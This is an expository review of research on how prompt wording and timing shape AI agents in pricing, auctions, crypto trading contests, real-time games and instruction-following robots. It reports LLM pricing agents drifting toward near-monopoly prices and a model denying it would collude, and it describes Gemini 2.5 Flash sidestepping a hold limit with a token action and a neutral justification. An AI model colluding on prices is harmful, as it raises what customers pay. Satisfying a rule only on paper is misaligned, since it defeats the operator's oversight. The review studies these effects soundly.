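Even the stronger reaction is mild. By these estimates, if a firm permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would come down only to about 1.87. The first firm would then earn about 39 per period, up from 33.75, so retaliation of this size would not deter a seller who calculated the consequences. The price-war warnings in the plans may matter more than the punishment the agents actually deliver, although estimates based on ordinary price movements could understate the response to a drastic cut.

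### Two true statements about an auction

Fish and colleagues also tested wording in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to each of them. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit.

The two prompts differed in a single clause. In the first, it was a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins. In the second, it was a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true, and both prompts kept long-run profit as the top priority. The agents earned an average of 0.115v each with the first prompt and 0.006v with the second. Since the two bidders' profits add up to v minus the winning bid, the auctioneer received about 0.77v with the first prompt and 0.99v with the second.

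This comparison is cleaner than the pricing experiment because so little of the text changed, but it is also smaller, with 12 runs per prompt. An edit to someone else's instructions cost the auctioneer more than a fifth of the revenue.

### What a regulator could check

If rival shops add similar reminders to their pricing agents' prompts not to undermine profitability, their customers may pay close to monopoly prices. A shopkeeper who adds such a reminder hasn't asked for anything involving competitors and has little chance of foreseeing this effect, which falls mainly on people who never see the prompt.

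The question has some practical urgency because, as Fish and colleagues note, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Investigators in cartel cases usually look for evidence that firms agreed on prices or communicated about them, but a search of these prompts would find no suspicious language. Asking the model does not reveal the risk either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

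A regulator could require approved wording, but even the undercutting prompt produced prices 15 per cent above the competitive level, and nobody has shown that it has the same effect in other models. Testing the complete agent in a simulated market looks more promising to me, although the result would depend on the instructions that the rival agents receive. The experimenters also knew the competitive price only because they had written the demand formula, and real markets don't come with a known formula.

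In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department argued that a company cannot claim to have a serious antitrust programme if no one there understands how its pricing technology works. Reading the prompt alone would not meet that standard.

### Real money every two or three minutes

Fish and colleagues could rerun their market from any earlier period. Nobody can do this on a live exchange, so the effect of an edit is much harder to isolate there. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the AI research company Nof1, describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company gave six models $10,000 each to trade without human intervention. The first season ended on 3 November 2025 after just over two weeks.

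The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader can go long to bet on a rise or go short to bet on a fall. Traders can also use leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money that backs it. At a leverage of 20, a move of 5 per cent in the wrong direction wipes out that money.

Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model the same system prompt and a new message with prices, technical indicators and its account state. The model could buy, sell short, hold or close a position. It also chose the size and leverage, gave a confidence score between 0 and 1, and wrote an exit plan with a profit target, a loss limit and a condition that would void the plan. At that pace, each model made roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions over the season.

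The interval between calls left time for long answers, and Nof1 set five of the six models to their highest level of reasoning. The targets and loss limits could close a position automatically if the price moved suddenly before the next call. This division of labour resembles the one Li and colleagues recommend.

### Column order and two names for cash

In trial runs before the contest, Nof1 found the models "highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes". For example, early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, with a note stating the order, but several models still read them from oldest to newest. In one later prompt, ten bitcoin prices rise from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. A model that read such a list backwards would see a fall of $256 and might bet the wrong way.

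An explicit note about how to read the list did not solve this, but reversing the list to match how the models were already reading it did.

Another problem came from using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. The models sometimes made the right assumption and sometimes became indecisive, until Nof1 clarified the definitions. This is close to a test of paraphrase sensitivity. Neither example involves an instruction about trading, so someone reviewing only the rules in the system prompt could easily have missed both.

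Nof1 doesn't give error rates before and after these fixes, so its reports are best read as engineers' observations. They are believable because each problem went away when Nof1 changed the text that seemed to cause it.

Nof1 also edited the prompt to reduce trading. In early runs, the models took many small gains that fees erased. The revised prompt required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage and tied position size to the model's confidence. The models still behaved very differently from one another. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports 238 trades by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the season.

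The edit's link to confidence may have let a model's habitual tone influence how much money it put at risk. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, but Nof1 found that reported confidence appeared unrelated to trading performance. Qwen also paid the most in fees, $1,654, although Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest, lists only 43 trades.

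One experimental version of the prompt forbade more than three "hold" actions in a row. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time because of the limit. It then issued an action that changed its trading plan, gave a neutral justification, and went back to holding. The rule changed the sequence of actions but not the position, which Nof1 had presumably wanted the model to reconsider.

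### A position held through 443 decisions

Nof1 documents in detail a trade in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 on 19 October 2025. The position was worth about $67,000, on an account of about $10,300. Claude planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted Claude for a new decision 443 times, and Claude kept the position each time. The price then reached the target, and the position closed automatically with a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

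The model retained nothing between these calls, but every new prompt included its exit plan. The consistency is still notable, since even a 1 per cent chance of an unplanned sale at each call would almost certainly have ended the trade early. However, Claude never had a reason to sell under the plan, because the price stayed between the two limits and the momentum indicator that would have voided the plan moved away from its threshold. The trade shows that a model can follow a written plan many times in a row under easy conditions.

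Nof1 chose this trade as an illustration, and other models had more trouble with their own plans. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro more often abandoned its plan and closed early. GPT-5's output showed uncertainty about how to apply its own phrase "EMA20 reclaim". A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5 per cent gain at 4,477.47, which is only 0.3 per cent higher. Its later output identified the discrepancy and showed hesitation, and the model kept the position instead of taking the profit.

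### Profits, losses and luck

Only two models finished the first season with a profit. Protos reports gains of $2,232 for Qwen and $489 for DeepSeek, and losses of $3,081 for Claude, $4,531 for xAI's Grok 4, $5,671 for Gemini and $6,267 for GPT-5. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About 10 per cent of the random traders did as well as the best model had done at that high point. If six independent traders each had that chance, at least one would succeed 47 per cent of the time. The models' accounts were not fully independent, because they traded the same coins, but it was not very surprising that one of them made that much profit. Ross also found that the final results were no better than random.

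The number of trades was also small. All six models made money on between 25 and 30 per cent of their trades. For Claude's 38 trades, a rate of 28 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if we treat every trade as independent. Nof1 lists the short season, the small samples and possible bias from the prompt among the flaws, and warns that early successes may have been luck.

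The losses were probably not peculiar to this contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026) cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 arenas in which AI models trade or make other market decisions. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

### The same models under four sets of instructions

The first season gave every model the same instructions, so it could compare models but not prompts. Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and came closer to a test of prompt edits. Eight models traded contracts on US stocks, each with four separate accounts of $10,000. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the four versions:

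- New Baseline gave the models market news, memory and a way to learn from earlier results.
- Monk Mode emphasised preserving capital and managing risk.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rank and its rivals' results.
- Max Leverage required high leverage in every trade.

Sina reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together they lost about a third of their money. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.59 per cent with Situational Awareness and 12.11 per cent across all four versions. If the second figure is a simple average, its other three accounts gained an average of only about 4.6 per cent. The difference may not be due to the instructions alone, because Situational Awareness also supplied new information about rivals. Sina points out that the experiment can't separate a reaction to the rankings from the effect of market conditions.

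*Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a science-fair paper by Lu, compares two of DeepSeek's accounts up to 12 December. The New Baseline account fell to $4,946 and the Monk Mode account rose to $10,730. Lu attributes Monk Mode's better result to its restrictions, which discouraged frequent trading.

The trading records are hard to reconcile with the idea that caution explains a difference of nearly $5,800. In the last five days, the Monk Mode account made about 900 trades, compared with 1,080 for New Baseline. Over the whole period, however, it paid $1,923 in fees, 47 per cent more than New Baseline, and average leverage was 9.4 in both accounts. The instruction to be cautious seems to have modestly reduced the number of trades and had no effect on leverage.

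Trading behaviour is a better measure of a prompt edit's effect than profit. A prompt can influence how often a model trades and how much it borrows, but whether those choices make money also depends on the market. Measuring the number of trades, position sizes and rule breaches would remove much of the noise that the market adds.

It would not remove all of it, because each model had only one account per set of instructions. Two accounts with the same model and prompt can also drift apart, and Nof1 had already seen rankings change between trial runs. Running several identical accounts at once would show how far they drift. According to Sina, Nof1 plans longer runs and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, but the second season had not started by late November 2026.

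## Fast video games: what happens when the model answers too late

The trading models in Alpha Arena had two or three minutes for each decision. Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993, allows far less time. The game advances 35 times a second, and monsters keep coming while the player decides what to do. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) compared four language models at this game with a tiny model that can only play Doom.

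### Doom without a stated goal

The player stands in a circular arena, and enemies approach from every side for up to 60 seconds. A program converts each frame into a 40-by-25 grid of characters that show how bright each part of the picture is. A second grid gives distances as digits from 0 to 9. The model answers with one or two of four actions: shoot, move forward, turn left and turn right.

The specialised model has 1.3 million parameters, while Nemotron-120B, one of the language models, has 120 billion. The specialised model learned from 31,645 frames that one of the researchers recorded in about two hours of play. It takes no written instructions, so any goal it has comes from imitating that player.

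| Model | Delay per decision | Episodes | Kills, normal pace | Kills, slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 0.031 s | 10 | 178 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 s | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.92 s | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Nemotron-120B | 8.9 s | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.3 s | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the normal pace, the four language models killed 13 enemies in 28 episodes, or about 0.5 per episode. The specialised model averaged nearly 18 per episode.

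The last column comes from a rerun meant to help the slow models. The program requested a decision every 0.57 seconds of game time instead of every 0.11 seconds. The language models' combined kills fell to 6, although they should have risen if delay had been the main problem. The specialised model also did much worse, probably because it could correct its aim only a fifth as often. The rerun is therefore a poor test of delay, because it changed both the time available and the precision of control.

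The delay may not have mattered even at the normal pace. Nemotron made an average of 88 decisions per episode at 8.9 seconds each, which is 13 minutes of computing in a game that lasts at most one minute. The game must have paused for each answer, or Nemotron could not have made a fresh decision at every step. If so, its low score reflects poor play. Golchinfar and colleagues describe enemies crossing the arena while a slow model computes its answer, but they also give reasons for low scores that would apply in a paused game. The language models' tokenisers merge runs of repeated characters, which damages the layout of the grid, and each frame is sent as a new prompt with no information from the last.

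The prompt identifies the game as Doom, explains the two grids and lists the actions, but it contains no instruction to kill enemies or even to stay alive. More than 60 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's actions were turns, and it never killed anything. Golchinfar and colleagues attribute this to the missing objective, which they think led the model to default to self-preservation.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because they never ran a prompt that stated an objective. The other three language models received the same prompt and did kill a few enemies. They could have tested the explanation cheaply by adding a sentence such as "Kill as many enemies as you can" and playing ten more episodes, since all the language-model runs together cost $15 to $30.

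They did make another change to the prompt, adding the distance grid. Before that, GPT-4o-mini survived for an average of 54 decisions, compared with 104 in the main run. The 54 comes from preliminary trials, so other settings may have differed too.

The benchmark included no frontier models, so its results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. Surviving the enemies also doesn't guarantee success. *VideoGameBench* (2025) includes the first level of Doom II in a version that pauses while the model generates its response. Agents that survived all the enemies often walked back and forth near the start and never reached the exit. The level requires only two turns, and a researcher who had never played it finished in under 20 seconds.

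### The same games, paused and running

The effect of delay is clear when the same model plays the same game twice, once with the clock stopped while it answers and once with the clock running. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The World Won't Wait* with six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake, Tetris and a game where the player flies a bird through gaps between pipes. They scored progress from 0 to 100, where 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as passing 25 pipes.

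The experiment compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, with Jev, a decision model that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing text. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds per answer, while Jev took about half a second. Both received the same instructions and the game state as text.

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 43.9 and Jev 28.3. With the games running, the delay cut GPT-6.1-sol's score by about 97 per cent to 1.5, below Jev's 13.5. GPT-6.1-sol also cost 46 times as much per task ($0.51 against $0.011).

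A delay of less than a second can be too long. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it had seen. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, but the answer took 824. By then the snake had moved down a row, and the left turn led it into a deadly decoy. The outcome depended on the age of the action, which is the time from the observation until the action takes effect. This can be longer than the model's response time, because an answer may also have to wait for the next tick of the game.

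*Gym-Anything-RT* slowed 100 short visual games by different factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent at normal speed, 17 per cent at a quarter of the speed, 48 per cent at a sixteenth, 57 per cent at a sixty-fourth and 75 per cent with the games paused. The model, games and instructions were the same throughout, so most of its failures at normal speed were due to lack of time. A live attempt took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 on average.

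A slow model also gets fewer chances to act. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses its games while the model answers, then advances them by the measured delay. Players completed about 18 actions per game this way instead of about 42, and more matches ended in low-scoring draws.

People still have a large advantage in fast games. In *Realtime-Bench*, human players completed 72 per cent of the game tasks, and the best of 12 frontier models completed 31.7 per cent. The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On web tasks with unfamiliar written rules, however, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2 per cent and people completed 7.3 per cent.

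### A slow model writes instructions for a fast one

Pan and colleagues also tested prompt edits in running games. They kept Jev's weights fixed and had GPT-6.1-sol rewrite its instructions between games, which let them use the slow model's reasoning without waiting for it during play. One round worked as follows:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks in a running game, and a program records its observations, actions and delays.
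2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures, returns to saved moments in the game and tries other actions with the clock paused or slowed.
3. It drafts new instructions, Jev tries them at normal speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays ten further tasks with the final draft. The new instructions replace the old ones only if the score goes up.

The table gives Jev's average score on a separate set of ten tasks per game. Each game kept its old instructions if the new ones failed the check in step 4.

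| How GPT-6.1-sol prepared the instructions | Jev's average score |
|---|---|
| No new instructions | 13.51 |
| From records of failures alone | 13.08 |
| With its own practice | 14.14 |
| With trials by Jev | 13.07 |
| With both | 19.35 |
| With both, after a second round | 24.19 |

New instructions nearly doubled the score, but only when GPT-6.1-sol had tested its ideas and observed Jev using them. Instructions based only on past failures were no better than the originals, and some were harmful. In Snake, these instructions lowered Jev's score on the checking tasks from 16.6 to 5.3, so they failed the check.

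Many of the successful rules were about timing. In Mario, Jev had to release the jump button before starting another jump, and allow for how old its action would be by the time it reached the game. In the bird game, Jev had to flap at once if waiting would leave the bird below the next gap when it got there. Jev was no faster with these rules, but it only had to recognise the situation because the slower model had already worked out what to do.

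Wording was only part of the effect, because the instructions could also include conditional rules for the surrounding program. In Tetris, one such rule allowed a second call when a piece could no longer reach the chosen position. Pan and colleagues tested each set of instructions as a whole, so the results don't show which rules helped most. The full process cost $24.39, which is cheap for software, but it requires being able to save and replay the game.

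They then gave the same instructions, unchanged, to three other models. The average score of StartLux 4B, a small decision model, rose from 12.2 to 25.1. About four-fifths of that gain came from Temple, a running game in which the model's score rose from 2 to 64.5. The larger StartLux 27B improved from 16.6 to 20.4 on average, but its Tetris score fell from 33 to 24. The average score of MiMo, a fast language model, rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Instructions developed for one model can therefore help another, but they need to be tested on each game.

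*Gym-Anything-RT* offers a simpler example of a useful prompt edit. Many of its games have unfamiliar controls, which a player normally has to work out by trial and error. Adding a rulebook to the prompt raised the pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model than Astra, from 11.3 to 16.2 per cent. The rulebook described the controls and the effects of actions but didn't give solutions to the games.

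Astra improved much more when it could write and run code. Its pass rate in the running games rose from 9 to 31 per cent, because its scripts could watch the screen and act between Astra's answers. In a game about typing a code on a moving keyboard, Astra chose the method, and its script found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

### Changing a playing style with a number

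A fast game agent can also change its behaviour without reading any text. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained neural networks at Sony to play the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the combat game Horizon Forbidden West in different styles. The networks learned by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

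The first term rewards winning the race or the fight. Each other term rewards a style, such as saving tyres or using a particular weapon, and θ sets how much that style counts. Training covered many values of θ, which the network receives as an extra input. A user can therefore change the style while the agent runs, without retraining it or waiting for a language model.

These settings make explicit the trade-off that the greenhouse prompt left to GPT-4o. Raising the tyre-saving weight makes the driver gentler and slower, and a negative weight makes it drift through corners. But the designers have to choose the styles before training, so Capobianco and colleagues can offer only those they defined and rewarded, whereas a prompt can describe something nobody planned.

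### Tokens as a clock

In their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the provider's hardware or network. The game advances one step each time the model generates a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action.

The gym has three games, each with a different source of change:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of moving cars and returns to the start after a collision.
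- In Snake, apples appear and disappear while the snake has to avoid walls, obstacles and its own growing body.
- In Overcooked, the player makes and serves onion soup with a partner who follows a separate script.

The harder versions have longer crossings, more obstacles or a longer kitchen counter. Wen and colleagues scale the scores in each game so that 0 is the lowest result they observed and 1 is the highest.

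The games allow the model 32,000 tokens per step at the lowest time pressure and 4,000 at the highest. Each token took about 0.047 seconds on the service used, so a step lasts 25 minutes at the slowest setting and just over three minutes at the fastest. Even the fastest setting is slower than the trading contest. These games test whether a model can cope with a changing world, but they run much slower than Doom.

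Counting tokens instead of seconds avoids penalizing models for slow hardware, but it also hides real advantages in speed. *Realtime-Bench* compared six models at their high reasoning setting and found that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, built for quick conversation, ranked third by actual time and fifth when every token counted as the same amount of time. A token clock also can't measure decision models that don't report how many tokens they generate. An operator choosing a model for a real game needs to know the actual delay, while a researcher comparing ways of reasoning may prefer the token count.

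### Reacting, planning and doing both

Wen and colleagues compared several ways to use a language model in these games. Their reactive agent chooses an action at every step with DeepSeek V3, which answers without a long chain of thought. Their planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that may take several game steps to produce a list of actions. In another version, R1 writes a short program that chooses the actions.

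The paper's own design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. R1 plans without interruption, while V3, the fast model, waits until near the end of each game step. V3 then chooses the next action after reading the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, so R1 in effect edits V3's prompt at every step. The prompt describes R1's plan as a strategic reference that may be out of date and that V3 need not follow.

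The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Written program | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The planning agent performed best when it had plenty of time, but it was almost useless when the game moved too fast. In one game of Snake, it correctly foresaw that going for the nearest apple would lead to a trap, but the snake kept moving while the agent was thinking, then followed the outdated plan into a wall. The reactive agent didn't have this delay, and its score didn't change with the pace of the game, but it headed straight for the apple and was trapped.

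Harder games hurt the reactive agent more than AgileThinker. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In easy Snake, the reactive agent scored higher than AgileThinker (0.77 against 0.69), so adding a second model doesn't always improve the score.

The written programs worked well where a standard search could find the answer. In Freeway they scored about 0.95 at the two slowest settings, but in Snake they never scored above 0.24. Some of the Overcooked programs checked only what the player was holding, and left the player standing idle with an onion when all the pots were full.

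AgileThinker's advantage doesn't come only from using twice the computing power. When its two models had to take turns and share the number of tokens a single model would get, it scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked at the 8,000-token setting, still well ahead of either model alone. It also stayed ahead in all three games when Wen and colleagues ran them in real time, with a step every six minutes. Robots with a fast layer and a slow one divide the work similarly.

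### Telling or forcing a model to think less

Wen and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that uses only one reasoning model. They cut off R1's reasoning at a token limit and required it to act. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01 over the three games, compared with 0.39 for the model that didn't reason. R1 usually produced a useful action only when its reasoning would have ended within the limit anyway.

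The token limit greatly affected R1's score in medium Overcooked, which was zero with 4,000 tokens and 0.66 with 8,000. The reactive agent scored 0.37. In Freeway, R1 scored zero with either limit.

Operators can set a built-in thinking budget for some models, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its budget in Wen and colleagues' tests. With the budget set to match the game's pace, its score in Freeway fell from 0.93 at 32,000 tokens per step to 0.09 at 8,000 and zero at 4,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12 at every pace, so under strong time pressure it did better without thinking than with a small thinking budget.

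In its token-clock runs, *Realtime-Bench* told models in the prompt that every 64 tokens used up one second of game time and that a long answer would make them miss observations. The models didn't reliably adjust. When the operator raised the reasoning setting from low to high, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 44 to 30 per cent, although Kimi K3's rose from 24 to 36. With the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models in the comparison.

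In one real-time run, Gemini 3.8 Flash played Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Its prompt gave a ten-second limit for each move. The model repeated this limit in its reasoning but then kept rechecking coordinates. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time.

An AI judge classified 2,326 failed real-time runs and attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long. The notice about time wasn't enough to prevent these failures. It may have helped a little, but *Realtime-Bench* includes no runs without it for comparison.

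Lowering the reasoning setting helped some models more than others. In real-time play, it raised the average success rate from 10.7 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra stayed at about 42 per cent, perhaps because its average delay fell only from 4.0 to 3.3 seconds. The reasoning setting is part of the provider's interface, not the prompt, so these results don't show what adding a sentence such as "Think briefly" to the prompt would do.

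### Training a model against the clock

The right amount of thinking also changes during a game. A frog beside an empty road has time to plan its route, but one with a car approaching has to move. Schneider and colleagues trained a model to decide for itself how long to think. They used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, in Snake and in Frogger, a road-crossing game similar to Freeway. Their clock was much faster than Wen and colleagues', advancing the game one step every 50 to 400 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a 50-token step lasts half a second.

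The method has three parts. First, the model learns by playing games that continue while it thinks. Ordinary reasoning training uses games that pause while the model thinks, so it never loses anything by thinking longer. When the game keeps running, a car can hit the frog before the model answers, and the model learns from the lost reward to take time into account.

The second part deals with stale observations. Normally a model receives a new observation only after it acts. Schneider and colleagues instead add each new game state to the model's context as soon as it appears, even in the middle of its reasoning. If a car moves, the model can then revise its plan before choosing an action.

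The third part is a gradual increase in speed. Training starts with 1,600 tokens per game step, and every 40 training steps the allowance shrinks by a constant factor:

Δₙ = Δ_start × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, with ρ = (Δ_end / Δ_start)^(40/640).

Here Δₙ is the allowance at training step n, and ⌊n/40⌋ is the number of reductions so far. For a final allowance of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.8, so each reduction cuts the allowance by roughly a fifth. The model can learn to play well first and then to do so faster.

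Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the share of the available reward the model earned in Snake, on the tasks it had trained on and on a new one.

| Training method | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 tokens | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
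| Running games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new observations while thinking | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in running games made the largest difference, raising the average from 0.07 to 0.55. Fresh observations helped most at 200 tokens per step, where the model had more time to use them. The gradual increase in speed mattered more at the faster settings. The experiment added this increase only after the other two parts, so its benefit might be smaller without them.

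The models failed in different ways depending on what they had learned. In a new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the model trained on games that wait for each move lost every time because something hit it before it acted. A version trained with a fixed cut-off always acted in time, but it made a fatal wrong move in 76 per cent of games and won the other 24 per cent. The model with all three parts won 69 per cent of games, losing 19 per cent to delay and 12 per cent to bad moves.

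The fixed cut-off was much less harmful here than in Wen and colleagues' tests, probably because the model had trained with it. At 400 tokens per step, the version with the cut-off won 97 per cent of the time, slightly more than the full method's 95 per cent. A fixed limit can work well when it allows enough tokens for the decision, but it is the same for difficult moments and easy ones.

AgileThinker earned on average only 18 per cent of the reward on new tasks in these faster games. It ran on the 4-billion-parameter model, with at most 400 tokens per step instead of thousands. Its success with the much larger DeepSeek models may therefore not carry over to small models and fast games.

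### What a prompt can do about timing

Schneider and colleagues did not test an untrained model with a carefully written instruction about the clock, so their results don't show that timing has to come from training rather than from a prompt. Pan and colleagues found that written rules about timing can help a great deal when the model is already fast enough to use them.

The difference lies in what the model must do to follow the instruction. "Flap at once if waiting would leave the bird below the gap" gives it an action for a situation it can recognise. To follow "Think less when you are short of time", it must judge, while it is thinking, whether more thought is worth the delay. The Gomoku game shows that a model can fail at this even when the deadline is available to it. A general request for shorter answers would have another weakness, because it would apply equally whether the road is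 empty or a car is approaching. The fixed cut-off in Frogger shows how much this can hurt performance.

An operator who can't retrain a model would probably gain more by choosing a faster one and writing specific rules for it. The rules need testing in a running game, because some instructions written for Jev made it play worse. Schneider and colleagues tested their training method on only one small model in two simple games, and it needs a game whose speed the trainer can control.

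A model trained for speed still needs instructions. In the new Snake task, the model had to eat five numbered items in order, a goal it had never practised and had to take from its prompt. Going from 200 to 50 tokens per step cut its reward from 0.89 to 0.60 on this task, but only from 0.94 to 0.85 on familiar tasks. The new task may be harder to play quickly, but the gap is a reason to test an edited goal at full speed, even if the model handles its old goals well.

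## Robots that take written instructions: does changing the words change the movement?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. An operator gives the robot a new task by rewriting the instruction, for example from "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl in the drawer". Several VLAs seem to follow instructions because they complete more than 90 per cent of the tasks they practised in a common simulated test, but they do much worse when researchers change the request or move the objects.

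### From an instruction to a burst of movement

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two leading VLAs, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. Each consists of two networks. The larger one, the backbone, began as a general model for pictures and text and processes the camera images and the instruction. The smaller one, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal results to produce the movement. In π0.5, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million.

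The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in small steps:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ × v(A(τ), o).

Here A is the draft movement, o stands for the images and the instruction, τ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of δ, and v is the network's estimate of how the draft should change. The network is trained by flow matching: it receives a blend of a recorded demonstration and random noise, and learns to predict the change that leads from the noise to the demonstration. The draft's starting numbers don't depend on the instruction, so the words can influence the movement only through v. Some other VLAs, such as π0-FAST, generate the movement as a string of tokens, as a language model generates text.

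Either way, the output is a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. In tests reported in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 predicted ten actions at a time, carried out the first five and then observed the scene again. An edited instruction that arrives during those five actions has no effect until the next chunk.

### Why a robot can learn to ignore the words

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through one task many times, usually in the same scene, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that this way of collecting data makes the instruction redundant. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the words "open the cabinet", the picture alone tells the model what to do. They express the argument as an inequality:

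I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

In this formula, ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera view. H(ℓ | v) measures how much uncertainty about the instruction remains once the view is known. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much knowing either the instruction or the action reduces uncertainty about the other, given the view. When each scene has one usual task, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be too, and training does very little to make the model use the instruction.

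To test this, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without any instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model trained with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO tasks | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
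|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The Goal tasks are different because all ten take place in the same scene. A robot that picked one of the ten at random would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, which is what the model without instructions achieved.

These results show that a model doesn't need the words in most practised scenes. A model trained with instructions may still use them, and the 97.4 per cent on Goal means it can at least tell ten familiar sentences apart.

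To address this, Lian and colleagues added a training objective that rewards the model when its internal plan for the action helps to predict the instruction. This raised average success on four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent.

### Nonsense words and reversed advice

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The simulated arm still reached for the salad dressing, and its path hardly changed. When they removed the bottle, the arm made the grasping motion at the spot where the bottle usually stood.

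Zhou and colleagues present the nonsense test as a demonstration and don't count how often the arm behaved this way. They ran it on the Object tasks, where the arm can succeed using the scene alone. It also isn't obvious what the arm should have done, since its training included no examples of a robot keeping still because a request made no sense.

A fault in the benchmark's released code affects some of its other results. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the code took each instruction from a file name. In the tests with reworded instructions and changed tasks, the robot therefore still received the original sentence, so it could seem to ignore new wording that it had never received. Chen, Hou and colleagues don't say whether the fault also affected the nonsense demonstration.

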